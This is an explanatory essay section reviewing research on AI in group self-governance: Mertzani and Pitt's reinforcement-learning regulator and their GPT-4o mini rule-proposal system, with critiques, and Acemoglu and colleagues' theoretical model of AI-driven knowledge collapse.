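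## What changes when AI takes part in the group's decisions?

In the simulations described so far, members learn only from each other, and the group's answer combines their individual answers. Two later models add AI. In the first, a learning algorithm sets the policy and members send it feedback. In the second, a language model suggests rules and a person decides whether to adopt them.

### An algorithm that sets the policy

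The first model comes from Mertzani and Pitt's *Requisite Social Influence in Self-Regulated Systems* (2024). A cloud-computing service has 100 members, each of whom submits one job per epoch, with a size and an urgency from 1 to 10. The learning algorithm, called the regulator, chooses how many jobs to run. The most urgent jobs run first, with ties going to the smallest. Members whose jobs run share the cost equally, including a fixed charge of 500. Running all 100 jobs instead of 10 lowers each member's share from about 55 to about 10 but makes the average wait much longer.

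The regulator has to learn what members want from the "noise" they report. A lower number means a more satisfied member. A member can base its report on any of four "voices", which give the 4voices algorithm its name:

- its own voice, which compares its delay with the average delay if every job had run, and divides the difference by what it paid
- the expert voice, which does the same for the average job and also considers how many urgent jobs the regulator turned away
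- foreground noise, which is the own voice of a neighbour, usually the one in whom the member has most credence
- background noise, which is the average own voice of 20 members picked at random.

Each member has an attention score for each of four voices, and the scores start equal. The member reports the voice with the highest score 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. It then raises one voice's score by 0.01 and lowers another's by the same amount.

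A learning goal that Mertzani and Pitt set for the whole group determines which score goes up. Members reward the voice closest to the experts' under the expert goal, and the one closest to the group's average report under the collective goal. The individual goal is meant to reward the voice that most increases the member's own satisfaction in the next epoch. In their lecture *Self-Regulation*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) say the three goals lead to a ground truth, a community truth and an individual truth, respectively.

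The regulator learns by deep Q-learning. Q is an estimate of how much reward an action will bring, now and later, in a given situation. After each action the algorithm corrects the estimate:

- new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If the old estimate is 10, a new experience gives 14 and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 10.4. There are too many combinations of 100 job sizes and urgencies to store in a table, so a neural network estimates Q, which makes the method "deep". The reward is the negative of the members' total noise. Training lasts 10,000 epochs, and the share of random choices falls from 100% to 10%.

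Average noise fell under the expert and collective goals, and the regulator eventually chose only policies of 50 to 80 jobs. It found no such range under the individual goal. Mertzani and Pitt conclude that members' feedback reaches the regulator only when members track the experts or the group, and that the system is then stable. The graphs for their first experiment average 10 runs, but those for the stability experiment show a single run, which Mertzani and Pitt call representative.

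### What can the regulator learn from the feedback?

The individual goal may have failed because of how Mertzani and Pitt wrote its update rule. A member scores each of the four voices by taking the voice's noise in the current epoch and subtracting the member's own noise in the next. It then rewards the voice with the lowest score. But the member subtracts the same number from all four scores, so the next epoch can't change their ranking.

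Suppose a member's own voice is at −9 and its neighbour's is at −12. If the member's own noise is −5 in the next epoch, the results are −4 and −7. If the noise is −13, the results are 4 and 1. The rule favours the neighbour's voice both times because it was already more contented. Members therefore learn to repeat the most contented voice they hear, and a regulator can't learn much from that. The finding is therefore weak evidence that self-interested members make poor informants.

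The own voice also doesn't reflect refused jobs. When the regulator turns away a member's job, the member keeps its previous noise level, so even after ten refusals in a row it still reports how satisfied it was when its job last ran. Only the expert voice reflects the urgent jobs left waiting.

Experts can do this because Mertzani and Pitt give them an overview of the whole system from the start. In the earlier simulations, specialists had to earn their status and could lose it. Here the experts are right by definition, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the earlier problem, finding the experts.

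The experts' formula also largely explains the range of 50 to 80 jobs. If sizes and urgencies are evenly spread, and a job's delay is the total size of all jobs up to and including it, the saving in delay per unit of cost is greatest at about 40 jobs. Credit for serving urgent jobs moves the best number to about 65, and any number from 50 to 80 scores within 7% of the best score. (In the printed formula, serving urgent jobs makes the experts less satisfied, which would favour about 10 jobs, but the sign is probably a misprint.) The regulator seems to have found the policies that Mertzani and Pitt programmed the experts to prefer. This is good evidence that the feedback works when members pass on the experts' view, but little evidence that those policies suit the members.

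Members' reports also became less diverse under the expert and collective goals, which Mertzani and Pitt describe as a trade-off between diversity and congruence. Much of this is arithmetic, because the experts all give the same value, so members who repeat it give the same report, and an average of 20 random members varies less than a quarter as much as a single member's voice. Members' experiences may differ as much as before, but those differences no longer reach the regulator. This could harm the group, which needs diversity to keep learning.

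### A language model that proposes rules

In the second model, a person makes the decision. In *Socially-Guided Machine Learning for Self-Organised Community Empowerment* (2025), Mertzani and Pitt connect a human user, a simulated community of 100 members and GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model is meant to help communities devise social arrangements, which are the rules, procedures and structures that members agree on to regulate themselves.

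Their motivating example is an open-plan office. People agree to silence their phones and set the air conditioning to the average of their preferred temperatures. Later they notice that the air conditioning runs when nobody is there, so they add a rule to switch it off when the room is empty.

The program tracks two kinds of empowerment. Each member has a number for each of five "cognitive dimensions": self-determination, competence, influence, knowledge and meaning. The community has six "health" properties: inclusivity, transparency, diversity, equality, accountability and satisfaction.

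The program first runs the community for 25 rounds without any arrangement, then looks for the cognitive dimension that has declined fastest. At this stage members' numbers only fluctuate randomly around fixed values, so the first "need" it finds is due to chance.

In one of Mertzani and Pitt's examples, the need is self-determination. The program prompts GPT-4o mini for an arrangement to improve it, and the prompt includes the fact that the community already knows "Promote active engagement". The model returns "Empower individuals to have a voice and take ownership in shaping their communities." The user can accept or edit this, and could also have written an arrangement themselves.

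If the user accepts, the program searches the text for terms from a vocabulary that Mertzani and Pitt compiled. The term "ownership", for example, scores one point each for self-determination, meaning, diversity and accountability. When the arrangement is fully effective, one point equals about 10% on a community health scale.

The arrangement's effectiveness depends on how long ago the user introduced it. Mertzani and Pitt model this with a Gamma curve, which also describes how a drug takes effect and wears off. With their settings, the effect peaks after about 40 rounds and falls to a tenth of its peak by round 100, though the program varies the height and timing at random. Members can also adopt a neighbour's cognitive numbers if they trust that neighbour at least as much as themselves. After another 25 rounds, the user sees updated charts and can keep the arrangement, replace it or start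 again.

### Where do the benefits come from?

In one of Mertzani and Pitt's example runs, the user accepts a proposal from GPT-4o mini about communication channels and collaborative tools. Empowerment rises, then declines as the arrangement's effect wears off. The program warns that the community is disempowered, the user accepts a new proposal, and empowerment recovers. Mertzani and Pitt call this self-healing. Another run compares several arrangements, which improve different dimensions and all do better than no arrangement.

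In two further runs, the community stays disempowered. In one, a careless user enters "I do not know" as an arrangement and then declines to change anything while empowerment falls. In the other, an impatient user asks for three proposals in quick succession.

These outcomes all follow from the program's settings. Community health is zero by definition until there is an arrangement, so any proposal with a recognised keyword will improve it once it takes effect. "I do not know" presumably contains no keywords and so adds nothing. An impatient user who replaces an arrangement every 25 rounds never sees its full effect, because on the basic curve it has reached about 68% of its peak by then and is still gaining strength.

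The score depends on the terms a rule contains and ignores what the rule would do to a community. "Ban open communication" would earn a point each for influence, inclusivity and transparency because it contains "open communication", and nothing in the steps that Mertzani and Pitt describe adjusts the score for the word "ban". The office's sensible rule about air conditioning might earn no points, while one of their examples, a long sentence about open communication, critical thinking and ethical behaviour, earns 22. Language models produce that kind of sentence very easily, so a household that proposes "take turns checking the boiler" would be at a disadvantage.

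The copying between neighbours is also odd. Members learn to use more empowered neighbours' numbers, and the community's average rises. Mertzani and Pitt interpret this as the emergence of expertise. Someone in the co-housing community could certainly pick up knowledge from a neighbour, but it is much less clear that they could pick up the neighbour's sense of self-determination.

The runs show that the parts work together as software, and Mertzani and Pitt call them a proof of concept. They report no human participants. They say they still need a substantial user survey to connect the keywords with empowerment, and a way to represent a real community's characteristics in the simulation. They also want a better detector of needs, a better interface, and groups of users or experts in place of a single user. They say that model misalignment, scale and the system's effects on human behaviour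 need more study. They eventually hope to run field trials, possibly in deliberative assemblies and co-housing projects.

The survey and the link to a real community matter most. Until the system has both, users who experiment with it learn about Mertzani and Pitt's vocabulary and Gamma curve, and might easily mistake this for knowledge about their own community.

### Who gains power when AI joins in?

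Mertzani and Pitt designed the system to guard against two ways of losing power. People may concede it unintentionally by deferring to an intelligence that seems superior to their own. In a co-housing community, for example, residents might approve every suggestion because they think the computer probably knows best. Somebody may also arrogate power by using AI as a proxy to strengthen a position they already hold, such as a landlord who has the software configured to favour the landlord's rules.

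Pitt and Mertzani propose "power-sensitive design". In *Innovation* (2024), another of the summer-school lectures, they say it aims to maximise the power of humans while limiting that of AI, and to share power among humans as equitably as possible. They define empowerment as a community's capability to control its own social arrangements. In the final lecture, *Societal Implications* (2024), they suggest that people could use the system to notice imbalances of power and try out rules that might reduce them.

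*The Architecture of Re-Empowerment* (2025) makes this part of a larger political argument. It links digital technologies, especially AI, to democratic backsliding and to "post-scarcity autarchy", by which Pitt and Mertzani mean government with complete control. As a remedy, they propose a combination of governance with many centres of decision, ethically run platforms, and people and AI working together on the basis of established social knowledge.

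The 2025 system offers some protection against conceding power, because no proposal takes effect until a person accepts it. But this only helps if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and Mertzani and Pitt brought in a language model because people have little experience of designing rules. They also conclude from the case of the impatient user that it is critical for users to follow the system's suggestions, which is awkward because the software is meant to limit the power of AI.

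Protection against arrogation is weaker because whoever writes the vocabulary decides what counts as empowerment. One user's approval also decides for all 100 simulated members, although Mertzani and Pitt define community empowerment as participation by those affected. The 4voices model has a similar weakness, since a person who controlled the experts' formula could steer the regulator without appearing to be in charge.

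### Could good advice stop people from learning?

A community might lose something even if the AI's advice is good and nobody abuses it. In Mertzani and Pitt's simulations, members are always willing to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a purely theoretical economic model in which willingness to learn depends on how good the AI is.

They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. To heat a flat well, a resident needs to know how boilers and insulation work, and that their flat faces north and they are out all day. In the model, knowledge of one's situation is useless without general knowledge. The same effort to learn produces both kinds, but the resident is rewarded for what they learn about their own flat. What they add to the community's general knowledge is tiny and mostly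 helps other people.

Agentic AI supplies the knowledge specific to a resident's own situation, for example by telling the resident to switch the heating on at six. The resident then has less reason to study, so they study less and contribute less to what everybody knows.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it, X, by its precision, which is higher when people's estimates are less uncertain. From one generation to the next it changes like this:

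- next X = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + new knowledge) + amount of change in the world)

If X is 2 and the amount of change is 0.25, people have to add 2 units of new knowledge to keep X at 2. If they add only 1, X falls to about 1.71. People then gain less from learning about their own situation, because they have less general knowledge to combine it with, so the next generation makes even less effort.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return to extra learning cuts effort by about 34%. Above 4, a community that starts below a certain threshold of knowledge eventually loses all of it, and if the AI's personal advice is accurate enough, so does a community that starts with a lot. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but some remains in the long run.

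Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, under an assumption about how much people already know about their own situation, greater AI accuracy eventually makes people worse off. For communities at risk of collapse, the best policy in the model may be a moratorium on agentic AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A regulator would need to know the thresholds, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate from data. An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, and they suggest it is less likely in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training keeps effort from falling too far.

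The evidence from outside the model is only suggestive. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, cites declining activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But fewer questions on Stack Overflow don't necessarily mean less new knowledge, because some of the missing questions may have already been answered there many times.

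Acemoglu and colleagues' result that general knowledge vanishes depends heavily on the assumption that AI adds nothing to it. AI clearly does add to it in fields where a computer can check the results, such as formal proofs. In an extension where AI adds to general knowledge, they find that general knowledge never disappears completely, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They also allow AI to improve the pooling of what people learn. If pooling improves fast enough as the advice gets better, their original result no longer applies.

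In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and that generations never overlap. Robbins argues that adding an older generation would change the results about stability. An older generation could well slow a collapse, since people who learned before AI could go on teaching, but it would prevent one only if enough of their students learned well enough to take over from them.

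In the model, people are better off and collapse is less likely when a community pools its members' knowledge more effectively, which favours Mertzani and Pitt's research. Their 2025 system could help or hinder this. A community that lets GPT-4o mini write its rules gets less practice at writing them, but a simulation that represented the community accurately could teach its members how rules work.

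The size of the community that an AI serves may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that combines people's beliefs and find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. This suggests that a co-housing community would do better with a system trained on its own affairs than with a general-purpose model that everyone uses, such as GPT-4o mini. If the AI updates too quickly, they also find no way of weighting its training data that reliably improves learning across a broad range of environments.
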